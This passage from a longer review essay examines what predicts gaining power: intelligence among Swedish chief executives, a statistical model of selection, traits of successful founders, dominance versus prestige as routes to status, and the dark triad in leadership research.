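Cognitive ability mattered more in larger companies, whose heads stood out more for reasoning and verbal skill than for technical comprehension. Men who ran a family firm they had founded or inherited scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than the heads of other firms.

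Adams and colleagues also checked whether an executive can be too clever. They split the top stanine into four groups, each about 1% of the population, and a straight line still fitted the pay data well. This supports the guess by Antonakis and colleagues that the peak they saw among middle managers would come at a much higher level of intelligence, or not at all, among chief executives. But the data cover only pay after appointment, so very clever men might still be less likely to get the job.

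Ability explains little of what the heads of large companies earn. They earned about 12 times as much as other Swedish men, and still 9.7 times as much after an adjustment for the two scores and height. Together, the three traits account for about 9% of the variation in pay among chief executives and 7% of the variation in the size of their companies.

American estimates are much higher. The psychologist Jonathan Wai estimated in 2013 that 38.6% of the heads of Fortune 500 companies had attended a university whose admission test scores "likely places them in the top 1% of ability". People in the top 1% would then be almost 39 times as common among these executives as in the population, compared with about four times for the top 4% in Sweden.

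Fortune 500 companies are on average larger than the Swedish ones, so their chief executives may well be somewhat more able. But Wai inferred their ability from the universities they attended, without testing them. Selective universities admit students for reasons other than test scores, and a famous degree brings contacts and a reputation that help a career regardless of ability. So the American figure probably overstates how many of these executives are exceptionally intelligent. The Swedish figure deserves more weight because it comes from each man's own test.

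### Politicians

The Nordic earnings studies contain little evidence on politicians. According to the Linköping statement, accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament differ in prestige, but those differences are unrelated to their cognitive ability. The six groups are not equally able, since physicians scored well above lawyers in the table, but the more prestigious groups are not systematically cleverer. Average scores rise with prestige before they level off, so members of parliament are probably cleverer than most of their voters. The evidence is thin, because Sweden's parliament has 349 seats and a sample of 59,387 men probably includes only a handful of its members. It also can't show whether ministers are cleverer than backbenchers, or election winners cleverer than losers.

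### The arithmetic of selection

There are too few prime ministers and very rich people to average, but a simple model shows what to expect. Suppose that ability and success in gaining power both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.27, the corrected correlation between intelligence and leadership in the general population. Call the most successful one person in a million "the top", which means ten people in a country of ten million.

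On a bell curve, the top one in a million are more than 4.75 SD above average in success. Their average success is the height of the curve at that cut-off divided by the share of people beyond it, or 0.00000495 ÷ 0.000001 = 4.95 SD. Ability rises by only 0.27 SD for each SD of success, so their average ability is 0.27 × 4.95, or about 1.34 SD above the mean, which is an IQ of 120.

| How rare the position is | Average ability of those who hold it | Equivalent IQ | Chance for someone with an IQ of 145, compared with the overall rate |
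|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | +0.72 SD | 111 | 6 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | +1.07 SD | 116 | 13 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | +1.34 SD | 120 | 21 times |

The last column uses the same model. Someone with an IQ of 145 is 3 SD above average in ability, so their expected success is 0.27 × 3, or 0.81 SD above average. Success varies around that expectation with an SD of √(1 − 0.27²), or 0.96. To be in the top one in a million, this person has to exceed that expectation by (4.75 − 0.81) ÷ 0.96, or about 4.1 of these smaller SDs. The chance of that is about 21 in a million, compared with 1 in a million for a random citizen and about 0.4 in a million for someone with an IQ of exactly 100.

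High intelligence is therefore a large advantage in the model, yet the people at the top are only moderately clever on average. About 1,350 people in every million have an IQ above 145, but only one in a million reaches the top, so very few of them can. People with lower scores are so much more numerous that those with other advantages fill most of the places. In the model, only about 4% of the top one in a million have an IQ above 145, and about 8% have a below-average IQ.

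An average IQ of 120 is also close to 118, the IQ of the ideal leader of an average group in Simonton's theory. But the model gives an average of 120 even though every extra point of IQ improves the odds, so finding that average among the world's rulers would not show that voters or parties reject brilliant candidates.

The result depends heavily on the correlation, which comes from studies of fairly ordinary leaders. If the correlation were 0.5, the average IQ at the top would be 137. The earnings data suggest a correlation above 0.27, because the top 1% of earners in Finland and Norway average about 1 SD above the mean in intelligence, while a correlation of 0.27 predicts 0.72 SD (first row of the table).

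The model accurately predicts the average ability of chief executives. The 148 heads of large companies are about one in 8,600 of the Swedish men, and the model predicts that a group this rare would average 1.06 SD above the mean. They averaged 1.04 SD on the army's tests.

The model predicts the spread of these executives' scores less accurately. It implies that 14% should have scored below average and 24% in the top 4%, but in the Swedish records only about 6% were below the population's median and 17% were in the top 4%. Companies seem to screen out low scorers more strictly than a constant correlation implies. Very high scorers reach these jobs somewhat less often than the model predicts, perhaps because many of them prefer to become doctors or scientists.

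## Who founds highly successful companies

A board or an owner appoints most chief executives, but founders appoint themselves. A founder who keeps a large stake in a company that grows very big can become far richer than any hired executive, so founding a company is one of the main routes to great wealth for people who don't inherit it. But few of the many people who start companies build very large ones, and the qualities that lead someone to start a company may not help much in making it grow that large.

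### Survivorship bias

Popular accounts of founders usually look for what famous successes have in common. This leads to *survivorship bias*, the error of studying only the cases that made it through a selection process. Jerker Denrell, who studied organisations at Stanford, illustrates the problem to his students by pointing out that all successful executives brush their teeth, but so do unsuccessful ones (Krakovsky 2004).

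Denrell got the idea at a seminar on serial entrepreneurs, people who had started several companies. The speaker said they were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that failing spectacularly also takes these qualities, because a founder who gives up early or persuades nobody can't lose much money.

The same thing happens with risk. Suppose 1,000 bold founders each have a 10% chance of building a company worth $10 million and otherwise lose everything, while 1,000 cautious founders each build a company worth $1 million. The two groups do equally well on average, but only about 100 of the bold founders' companies survive, each worth ten times as much as a cautious founder's. Anyone who looks only at existing companies will wrongly conclude that bold founders do better on average.

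Knowing that examples of successful founders are biased doesn't seem to stop people from being swayed by them. In a randomised experiment, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021, *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*) showed people successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, then asked them to bet on a new company. Those shown dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a company with a dropout founder than those shown graduates, even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased.

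Academic research can have a similar weakness. *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics associated with startup success* presents a recent questionnaire on six characteristics, based on founders' stories and interviews with experts. Successful founders scored between 0.83 and 1.77 standard deviations higher than corporate managers and aspiring entrepreneurs. At the top of that range, the average successful founder outscores about 96% of the comparison group. Earlier studies of broad personality traits typically found differences of 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. But neither comparison group consists of failed founders, so the questionnaire may measure what it takes to found any company, or how people describe themselves once they have succeeded.

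### Ability and rule-breaking in youth

Economists often count everyone who is self-employed as an entrepreneur, which puts the founder of a software company in the same group as a window cleaner. *Smart and Illicit* (Levine and Rubinstein, 2016) separates Americans who own incorporated businesses from the rest of the self-employed. Incorporation limits how much of their own money owners can lose, so it is most useful for large, risky investments. Owners usually incorporate at the start rather than after a small business succeeds. Of the people who ended a period of self-employment with an incorporated business, 85% had started the period with one.

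Their main data come from a survey that has followed 12,686 people since 1979, when they were between 15 and 22. Early on, the participants took a test of arithmetic, vocabulary and comprehension, and answered 20 questions about shoplifting, fighting, drug dealing, trouble with the police and similar matters. Some may have lied, but their later careers can't have influenced their answers.

People who went on to own incorporated businesses had scored higher on the test than others and had more self-esteem. They were also twice as likely as salaried workers to have taken something by force when young, and almost 40% more likely to have been stopped by the police. Levine and Rubinstein mainly find that ability and rule-breaking matter more together than separately. They compare an average person with someone at the 75th percentile on the test and a quarter of a standard deviation above average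 in rule-breaking. They calculate that this combination raises the odds of owning an incorporated business rather than having a salaried job by 6.6%.

Levine and Rubinstein call this a tight link, but the effect is small. If the average person had a 5% chance of owning such a business, the other person's chance would be about 5.3%. Incorporated owners and salaried workers also differed by only 0.2 standard deviations in rule-breaking, so most of these owners were not teenage delinquents.

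The study is mainly about who enters business. The median incorporated company had two employees in the year its owner began running it full time, and the average was 23. Levine and Rubinstein also found that the same traits predict earnings. In their sample of white men working full time, those who were both clever and rebellious when young had the largest increases in income after they incorporated. On average, the men's annual earnings rose by 29% of an average salary, but the median rise was only about a third as large, so a minority did very well. Even a large rise in income from a two-person firm, however, does not give its owner great economic power.

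### Family money

Family income also predicted who would own an incorporated business. Among people with the same test scores, personality measures and parental education, those whose parents' annual income was $100,000 higher, about the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles, had more than 55% higher odds of owning one. Test scores made only a slightly larger difference. Another of Levine and Rubinstein's regressions implies that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile on the test raises the odds by about 64%.

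Lack of credit could explain this, because a bank may refuse to lend to a beginner whose parents could provide the money. Family income made no comparable difference to who opened an unincorporated business, which typically needs less capital. But rich parents also supply contacts, and some run companies and can teach a child how to do it. A correlation can't separate the effect of money from the effects of these other advantages.

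A natural experiment, such as a lottery prize or an unexpected inheritance, would be a better test. But a windfall most affects people who lacked only money, many of whom will open small firms. Companies that grow very large usually raise most of their capital from outside investors, so family money probably matters more for getting started than it does later. Family money may contribute to extreme success mainly by letting more people try, and letting some of them try again after a failure.

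### Personality and founding teams

*The impact of founder personalities on startup success* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2023) covers 21,187 startups listed on Crunchbase, an online business directory, and uses software to estimate the founders' personalities from their Twitter posts. A startup counted as successful if it was bought by another company, bought another company, or sold shares on a stock exchange. By this standard 3,442 startups, or 16%, succeeded. Meeting this standard is much harder than starting a company, but it treats a modest sale the same as a stock market listing worth billions.

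In the study's best-known result, a program distinguished founders from employees by personality alone, correctly identifying 77% of the founders and 88% of the employees. Founders were more adventurous, more active and less modest. But the founders had all raised more than $100,000, while the employees came from the 112 occupations that produce the fewest founders. The program was separating two very different groups, and its accuracy doesn't show how successful founders differ from failed ones.

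McCarthy and colleagues did compare successful startups with unsuccessful ones in a separate analysis. Companies with three or more founders were more than twice as likely to succeed as companies with one. Successful teams also scored higher for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. But each team's score for a trait was that of its highest-scoring member, which favours large teams. On a bell curve, the highest score among three random people is on average 0.85 SD above the mean. Since successful teams tended to be larger, they would have scored higher even if personality made no difference.

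The researchers also sorted founders into six personality types and looked for combinations that did well, controlling for team size, industry and location. Three kinds of trio, such as one "Leader" with two "Developers", were more than twice as likely to succeed as other combinations. Six types can form 56 trios, so if the researchers tested all of them at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about three significant results. The sample also had only about 1.2 founders per company, so few of the startups can have had three founders with personality scores.

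McCarthy and colleagues warn that failed companies, especially those that fail early, are less likely to appear on Crunchbase, so survivorship bias affects this study too. They also mention evidence that a business failure can change how a founder writes on social media. If so, the software's personality estimates would partly reflect the company's outcome. Team size is more clearly related to success than personality is, although promising companies may also attract co-founders more easily.

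### Founders who try again

Repeat founders allow a different test of skill. If success comes from lasting qualities of the founder, people who succeeded with their first company should succeed more often with the next. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, examined 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that had raised venture capital (money from funds that buy stakes in young companies). They counted a company as successful if it had gone public or filed to do so by the end of 2007.

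Founders whose previous company had succeeded had an estimated 30.3% chance of success, compared with 21.8% for those who had failed before and 20.9% for first-timers, after adjusting for industry, year, location and investors. Having founded a company before helped little unless that company had succeeded. (These figures are from the published article. Lerner (2010), in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, a summary by one of the article's authors, gives 20% and 18% for the last two groups.)

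Previously successful founders had a modest advantage. About seven in ten of them did not succeed again. The gap between founders who had succeeded before and those who had not corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.09 between the results of a founder's two companies.

Some of that advantage may come from reputation. Engineers, suppliers and customers are more willing to deal with someone who has succeeded before, so even a lucky first success can make a second more likely. Gompers and colleagues found that founders who had succeeded before did equally well with experienced and inexperienced investors, while other founders did much better with experienced ones.

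| Founder's record | Chance of success with less experienced investors | Chance of success with more experienced investors |
|---|---|---|
| First company | 14.3% | 20.9% |
| Previous company failed | 17.7% | 25.9% |
| Previous company succeeded | 31.6% | 32.2% |

Experienced investors may be better at picking unproven founders, or they may help them more by finding staff and customers. Either explanation fits the table, since founders who are known to have already succeeded are easy to pick and need less help.

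Timing mattered a great deal. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. This is an extreme example, but the 34-point difference is more than three times the gap between previously successful founders and first-time founders. Gompers and colleagues argue that timing is partly a skill, because founders who had started a company in a good industry and year were more likely to do so again. They found no evidence that wealth explained this.

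These results measure something closer to great economic success than Levine and Rubinstein's do, but they still don't measure it directly. The companies already had backing from professional investors, and about a quarter of first ventures went public.

### Age and industry experience

*Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined US administrative data on firms, workers and owners, which included startups that weren't famous or backed by professional investors. Founders of the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new ventures were on average 45.0 years old when they started them. The results were similar for high-technology companies, for places with many startups, and for companies whose founders or investors had sold their stakes successfully. Azoulay and colleagues therefore reject the popular idea that youth is a key trait of successful founders.

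Founders who had already worked in their company's specific industry succeeded much more often than those who had not. This difference in success rates is more informative than the average age of 45, which doesn't show that ageing itself helps, since middle-aged people may simply start more companies.

Research that Gompers and colleagues cite suggests why. Amar Bhide found that many founders on the Inc. 500, a magazine's list of fast-growing private American companies, got the idea for their business while working for a previous employer. Aaron Chatterji found that medical device startups did better on several measures, including how quickly they got a product approved, if their founders came from prominent companies in the industry. But prominent companies may hire more able people to begin with, so ability may explain part of the benefit. The owners of incorporated businesses in Levine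 and Rubinstein's study had also earned about $28,000 a year more as employees than similar people who never started such a business.

Industry experience has the best evidence of any founder characteristic at this level of success, but the top 0.1% of companies is still a much broader group than the very top. If 100,000 companies start in a year, the fastest-growing 0.1% are 100 companies, and perhaps one of them will ever dominate an industry. If each company had a single founder, and the founder of that one were 20 instead of 45, the average age of the 100 founders would be only a quarter of a year lower.

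## Dominance and prestige as two ways to gain status

Founders appoint themselves, but most people who rise have to get others to defer to them. Some researchers argue that groups give influence to members who seem competent and generous, and none to bullies. Others argue that humans, like many animals, win rank through threats and fights. In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that both routes exist, and called the first prestige and the second dominance. "Status" in this research means any rank that makes others defer, including rank based on fear rather than respect.

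### The theory

Dominant people get their way because others fear what will happen if they refuse. The threat may be violence, but in modern societies it is more often the loss of a job or some other benefit. Henrich and Gil-White think humans share dominance with other primates, while prestige is probably unique to humans because it depends on learning skills by copying others.

In one theory of prestige, people who copied the best hunter or healer did better than people who copied just anyone. Skilled people have little reason to put up with learners, so learners flatter them and do them favours in return for access. Once this is common, newcomers who can't judge skill can copy whoever others defer to. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, explain that this shortcut helps when skill is hard to judge directly, as when game is large and widely scattered and a hunter's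 catch depends heavily on luck.

The theory predicts that people will watch dominant leaders in case they attack, though perhaps without making eye contact, and watch prestigious leaders to learn from them. It also predicts that followers will seek out prestigious leaders, copy them and move towards their opinions, sometimes on subjects outside the leaders' expertise. Followers will obey dominant leaders without coming to agree with them, and will avoid them when they can.

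Dominant and prestigious people also get different things from their followers. *Contra Simler on Prestige* (2015), a Slate Star Codex blog post, points out that subordinates do only as much as they must to avoid a dominant person's anger, while admirers may do far more. But a boss can demand a week of late nights, while a rock star who asked a fan to spend a week on his tax return would probably be refused.

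If the theory is right, people who obey a leader out of fear should stop soon after the leader loses the ability to punish them. But a leader admired for a skill should stay admired despite physical decline for as long as the skill is useful, and perhaps longer, because newcomers copy the people whom others already admire.

### An experiment with strangers

In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy, Henrich and colleagues (2013) tested whether dominance and prestige can both bring status within the same group. They put 191 Canadian students into 36 single-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. The groups then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, and each member earned $5 if the group scored well.

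Afterwards the students rated each other on dominance, with statements such as "I am afraid of him/her", and on prestige, with statements such as "I respect and admire him/her". The researchers measured each student's influence by group members' ratings, by the ratings of two outside observers who watched video, and by how close the student's private ranking was to the group's.

| Outcome | Correlation with dominance | Correlation with prestige |
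|---|---|---|
| Influence, rated by group members | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, rated by outside observers | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the group's ranking to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Liking, rated by group members | −0.06 | 0.73 |

Dominance and prestige were almost unrelated (r = 0.01), and each predicted influence even when the analysis included the other. Group members liked the prestigious students, while outside observers found the dominant ones slightly less likeable than average. Being liked didn't explain why either dominance or prestige predicted influence.

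The first row of the table is the weakest evidence, because the same people rated both dominance and influence. The third row uses the most objective measure, and its correlations are small. A student could also score high on that measure because their private ranking happened to match what the group would have chosen anyway.

There was also little fear in these groups. The average dominance score was 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.9 for prestige, and students who met for 20 minutes could hardly harm each other. The dominant students may mostly have been forceful talkers. Dominance scores correlated at 0.69 with how assertive and self-confident students seemed, so they may partly reflect extraversion.

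Another problem is how to define dominance. In earlier experiments by the sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway, an actor who behaved in a domineering way gained no influence when others resisted. Cheng and colleagues reply that the actor had failed to frighten anyone, so these were only attempts at dominance. They therefore measured dominance by how group members saw a person, including whether they felt afraid. This is reasonable for testing the theory, but it leaves out everyone who tried to intimidate the group and failed. The results suggest that people who succeed in intimidating others have influence, but they don't show that trying to intimidate people is likely to help someone rise.

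In a second study, 59 other students wore eye-trackers while they watched six 20-second clips of three people from one of the groups. After the researchers controlled for seating and speaking time, each extra point of dominance or prestige on the 7-point scale attracted about 2 percentage points more of the viewers' glances. Sitting in the middle attracted 6 percentage points more. Dominant and prestigious people therefore both drew attention, as the theory predicts. But the viewers had nothing to fear from people in a video, so the study couldn't test whether people avoid a dominant person's eyes.

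### Strength and allies among apes

Dominance among apes can depend on allies as well as strength. Frans de Waal's *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982) describes three rival males in a colony at the zoo in Arnhem in the Netherlands. Yeroen, the oldest, lost the top rank to Luit and could no longer win it back himself, so he helped the younger Nikkie become the top male. Yeroen gained a good deal from this because Nikkie could not hold his position without him. Later the two of them injured Luit so badly that he died. The strongest individual clearly did not always win in this colony, though it is a single captive group and de Waal's account relies on his interpretation of the animals' behaviour.

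*Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combined 30 years of records from six wild bonobo communities. Males are larger than females, but they submitted in 61% of 1,786 conflicts between the sexes. Females formed coalitions, 85% of which attacked males.

Surbeck and colleagues compared three explanations for female power in bonobos. The first was that males fight often when a group has many of them, and the losers then rank below some females. The second was that females gain leverage when several seem fertile at once, because no male can guard them all. The third was that females gain power by forming coalitions. The frequency of female coalitions predicted how often females won conflicts with males, but the share of males and the overlap in females' fertility signals did not. In the Kokoalongo community, females formed a coalition about every 11 days,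 and males submitted in 98% of conflicts with females in 2020. In Ekalakala, females formed a coalition about every 125 days, and males submitted in 18% of such conflicts in 2016.

The coalition data cover only 15 community-years, and the result just missed statistical significance in some versions of the analysis. Females who already win most conflicts may also recruit partners more easily. Allies seem to help males too. In two or three of the five communities with detailed data, the top male's mother lived in the group. In Kokoalongo, no adult male's mother lived in the group.

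Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*, compared 121 primate species and found no link between female coalitions and female dominance across species. Body size mattered more, with dominance shifting quickly towards males in species where males were over 50% heavier than females. Still, males won nearly all conflicts with females in only 25 of 151 populations. Strength seems to decide dominance when the size difference is very large, but allies can matter a great deal when it is not.

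Human victims of a bully can talk and plan together, which makes it easier to form a coalition against him. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that hunter-gatherers stay fairly equal because the rest of the group unites against anyone who tries to dominate it. They mock him, ignore his orders, expel him or, in extreme cases, kill him. In his view, most people would like to dominate others but dislike being dominated even more, and together they are stronger than any one man.

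Boehm's work belongs to a tradition that treats equality as the normal result of foraging and assumes that early humans were equal because many modern foragers are. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) questions that tradition. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (Morgan, Watson and colleagues, 2026) also mentions growing evidence of hierarchies in several foraging populations. Boehm's mechanism could still operate in many groups without making them equal. It would restrain bullies much more than admired experts, whom others follow by choice.

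### Evidence from small-scale societies

The theory requires that skill earn prestige, and Jiménez and Mesoudi review much of the field research that can test this. Zachary Garfield and colleagues examined more than 1,000 ethnographic texts on leadership from 60 cultures and found that prestige was associated with knowledge and skill. Among the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania, men with a reputation as good hunters were better archers, could pull a stronger bow and knew more about animal calls, though their eyesight was no better.

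The Tsimane, who hunt, forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, are the most informative case because the skills they value are changing. Christopher von Rueden and colleagues found that a man's hunting ability was strongly linked to how much others respected him, but good hunters had no more influence than others when the community met to settle a dispute. Men with more schooling and better Spanish had more influence, and those skills have become more useful as contact with the outside world has grown. Admiration for hunters seems to have outlasted their usefulness, as the theory would allow, but it doesn't give them extra influence over decisions. This suggests that gaining power requires a skill people currently depend on.

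The same research is less clear about what happens as leaders age. Men's success in physical confrontations, ability to get their way in a group, influence in the community and respect all rose with age and then fell. Hadza hunters' reputations also declined after their skill peaked between the ages of 40 and 55. Prestige and physical strength may therefore fade at similar ages in these societies, where many valued skills are physical.

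Other results count against the theory. When another team asked Tsimane villagers to name important men, 72% of the nominations were for holders of formal positions and only 2.5% were for being knowledgeable. Knowledge of medicinal plants didn't predict who was nominated for personal qualities. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found both kinds of hierarchy, but neither was related to knowledge of the task at hand. Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that the evidence doesn't yet settle whether skill earns prestige, partly because many studies measure a person's reputation for skill instead of the skill itself.

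The traits that earn prestige also depend on the audience. According to *Dominance and Prestige*, intelligence may earn respect in academia, while physical ability may earn it in a sports team. High cognitive ability can therefore bring a mathematician great status among mathematicians but none among voters.

### Feared experts and admired warlords

Many powerful people are both feared and admired. The theory allows for this because dominance and prestige describe relationships rather than types of person. Cheng and colleagues give the example of schoolteachers, who may frighten some pupils and impress others. In their experiment, students who scored high on both dominance and prestige had roughly as much influence as the two effects added together would predict, so neither effect weakened or strengthened the other.

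Zeng, Cheng and Henrich describe three situations in which one person is likely to have both dominance and prestige. An organisation may promote a skilled person to a post with the power to punish. Qualities that frighten some people may benefit others, as when a fierce fighter protects his village. And people may mistake a forceful manner for competence.

A warlord can gain status through both dominance and prestige. His enemies fear him, and his followers admire his skill in war but also know that he punishes deserters. According to *Rebels with a cause*, people are usually reluctant to choose dominant leaders, but their preference for them increases during economic uncertainty and competition between groups. An outside threat can thus lead people to follow a man for the same qualities that make him frightening. To tell the two routes apart, researchers would need to know how many followers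 would stay if he could no longer punish them, which they can seldom observe while he is in power.

The strongest criticism is that the two routes overlap so much in practice that separating them explains little. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that power and respect usually go together in the groups that psychologists study. But *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, a more recent review of how displays of pride affect others, reports that dominance and prestige were distinct in every study that measured both and accounted for their statistical overlap.

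*The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* cites evidence from both industrial and small-scale societies, though it also refers readers to researchers who disagree. Dominant and prestigious people also behave differently. Cheng's doctoral thesis, also called *Two ways to the top* (2013), found that dominant people lowered the pitch of their voices in the first minutes of the group task, while prestige had no consistent relation to pitch.

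So people can distinguish fear from admiration, but it is less certain that fear can take someone to the top without an office, money or allies. Cheng and colleagues' example of a dominant leader is Henry Ford II, who ran the Ford Motor Company from 1945 to 1980 and reminded subordinates who contradicted him that his name was on the building. But he was the founder's grandson, and his employees had to put up with his temper because he already controlled their jobs. His case shows that a feared man can keep power, but it provides little evidence about whether being feared helps anyone gain it.

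Open intimidation may work mainly where the law is weak. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025) studied social networks in rural Colombia. In *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, they argue that human dominance is overt mostly in conflict zones and criminal groups, and takes subtler forms elsewhere.

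## Ambition, ruthlessness and the dark triad

The example of Henry Ford II can't show whether a hard or selfish character helps anyone gain power. To find out, researchers have to measure character separately from the position a person holds, ideally before they hold it. Psychologists have tried to do this for ambition and several unpleasant traits, mostly among students, employees and managers.

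### What the traits are and how psychologists measure them

Ambition is a lasting drive to succeed, whether in wealth, rank or achievement. The motive for power is the narrower wish to influence or control other people. A chemist may be desperate for a Nobel Prize but have no wish to run a department. Many people are reluctant to admit wanting power, so the psychologist David McClelland inferred the motive from stories people made up about pictures, counting how often the characters tried to persuade, control or impress somebody.

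Ruthlessness has no standard test. The nearest measures are disagreeableness (the low end of agreeableness in the Big Five) and three traits psychologists call the *dark triad*.

| Trait | What it means | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeableness | Quarrelsome, cold and selfish behaviour | A Big Five questionnaire |
| Narcissism (dark triad) | An inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration | The Narcissistic Personality Inventory, which offers pairs of statements, such as liking to be the centre of attention or preferring to blend in |
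| Machiavellianism (dark triad) | Cynicism about other people and a readiness to manipulate them | Agreement with statements about manipulation, some of them from Machiavelli |
| Psychopathy (dark triad) | A lack of empathy and remorse, often with impulsiveness | A trained assessor's checklist for clinical cases, and questionnaires for everyone else |

Leadership researchers study these traits at *subclinical* levels, meaning in people without a diagnosis. Few chief executives will fill in a questionnaire about their own narcissism, so some researchers use public clues, such as how prominent the chief executive's photograph is in the annual report. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, warn that researchers who devise the measures of both narcissism and success may unintentionally favour the result they expect.

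### Ambition

In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman began to follow a group of Californian children who had scored very high on intelligence tests. Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller (2012), in *On the Value of Aiming High*, used seven decades of records on 717 of them. An article from Judge's university, *Go-getters fall short in happiness and health, new study shows* (Chapla, 2012), reports that the ambitious ones went to better universities, had more prestigious careers and earned more, but that ambition did much less for their happiness and health.

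Everyone in the sample was highly able, so differences in intelligence probably explain little of this gap. Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller describe ambition as a "middle-level" trait that stems partly from more basic characteristics and affects careers more directly than they do. If so, personality may be linked to leadership partly because people with certain personalities aim higher.

But prestige and pay are not power, and a study of gifted children can't show how much ambition helps people of average ability. Ambition also can't explain much about who reaches the very top, since the able Swedes who went into management far outnumbered those who ever ran a large company.

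### Narcissism

Grijalva and colleagues pooled 54 samples and found that, after correction for measurement error, narcissism correlated 0.16 with leader emergence and 0.03 with leader effectiveness. If one person in ten becomes a leader, as in the earlier example, a correlation of 0.16 implies about a 13% chance of becoming one for someone 1 SD above average in narcissism and 7% for someone 1 SD below. Intelligence gives a slightly larger advantage.

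Most of the evidence on emergence comes from people who hardly knew each other. Twelve of the 18 samples were undergraduates, typically in leaderless group discussions. The correlation was 0.18 where the raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 where they had known them longer, though the second figure comes from only five samples and the gap could be due to chance. The gap does fit an experiment by the psychologist Delroy Paulhus, whose discussion groups met for several weeks. Members described the narcissists as confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but as hostile, arrogant and cold by the last.

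Narcissists also tend to be extraverts, and this seems to account for their whole advantage in becoming leaders. Narcissism correlates at 0.55 with extraversion, which correlates at 0.33 with emergence as a leader. If narcissism had no effect of its own, its correlation with emergence should be about 0.55 × 0.33, or 0.18, which is close to the actual 0.16. With extraversion held constant, the effect of narcissism was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Assertiveness is arguably part of narcissism, so holding extraversion constant removes some of the trait itself, but the vanity and sense of entitlement that remain don't seem to help people become leaders.

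Grijalva and colleagues suspected that moderately narcissistic people make the best leaders, and tested this on 1,713 employees in six organisations. The relationship between narcissism and leadership ratings curved in the expected direction in all six, but the curve was statistically significant in only two. On average it explained less than 0.5% of the variance in ratings, an effect so small that it hardly matters for who rises. The data came from Hogan Assessment Systems, which sells the narcissism test used in the study and employed one of the co-authors.

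### Psychopathy

*In Search of the Psychopathic Leader* (Palmen, 2021) describes the psychologist Robert Hare's theory that psychopathic features can resemble the qualities companies look for in talented leaders. For example, recklessness might pass for decisiveness. Newspapers have made much stronger claims, with headlines such as "1 in 5 CEOs is a psychopath".

Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined 92 samples and found only a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and emerging as a leader, and a weak negative one with being an effective leader. Psychopathic tendencies had a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, in which a leader inspires followers with a vision. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

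The results differed between men and women. Psychopathic men were slightly more likely to become leaders and got slightly better ratings as leaders, while psychopathic women were no more likely to lead and got worse ratings. In an essay for general readers, Landay and Harms put this down to people excusing or even encouraging behaviour in men that they punish in women. They also report that employees strongly disliked leaders of either sex who had psychopathic tendencies.

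In *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a survey of 3,387 people, the total psychopathy score correlated at 0.13 with the number of leadership positions people had held and at −0.06 with income. Most of the link with leadership came from fearless dominance (0.15), a mixture of social confidence and calm under pressure. Coldheartedness, the part closest to ruthlessness, correlated at 0.05 with leadership. Impulsive and self-centred people tended to have lower incomes (−0.15).

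A correlation of 0.13 is far too small to justify the headlines. If "psychopath" means someone in the most psychopathic 1% of the population, and the correlation is the same at the top as elsewhere, then by the bell-curve model used earlier for intelligence, psychopaths would hold about 3% of the posts that one person in 10,000 reaches. That is three times their share of the population, which is worth worrying about, but they would hold 20% of the posts only if the correlation were about 0.39.

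Boldness may be the only part of psychopathy that helps at work. *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?* reports that bold employees later rated their own performance higher, and that subordinates saw bold managers as less abusive but mean and uninhibited managers as more abusive. Being confident and calm in a crisis doesn't make someone a psychopath, so calling boldness psychopathic may make ruthlessness look more useful than it is.

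The darker traits appear to be a handicap in ordinary work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) found from 245 samples that people higher in Machiavellianism and psychopathy did their jobs less well. PsyPost describes a newer meta-analysis of 166 samples, published between 2008 and 2024, in which more psychopathic people also performed worse at their tasks and did less to help their organisations. But promotion doesn't always follow performance, so this is only indirect evidence about who rises.

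### Disagreeable students fourteen years later

Most of these researchers measured personality in people who were already at work, and often already leading, so power may have shaped the traits. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *People with disagreeable personalities* by using personality tests that students at American universities had taken before starting their careers. In 2018, an average of 14 years after the tests, the researchers contacted the same people to find out how much power they had. They had registered their analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose the analysis that gave the most interesting result.

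The first study had 457 participants, who reported their influence over decisions, their control over subordinates and their rank. Anderson and colleagues measured power rather than pay or prestige because a well-paid lawyer, for example, may have little power within her firm. In the second study, 214 other participants also gave the researchers their colleagues' addresses, and 540 of those colleagues rated the participants.

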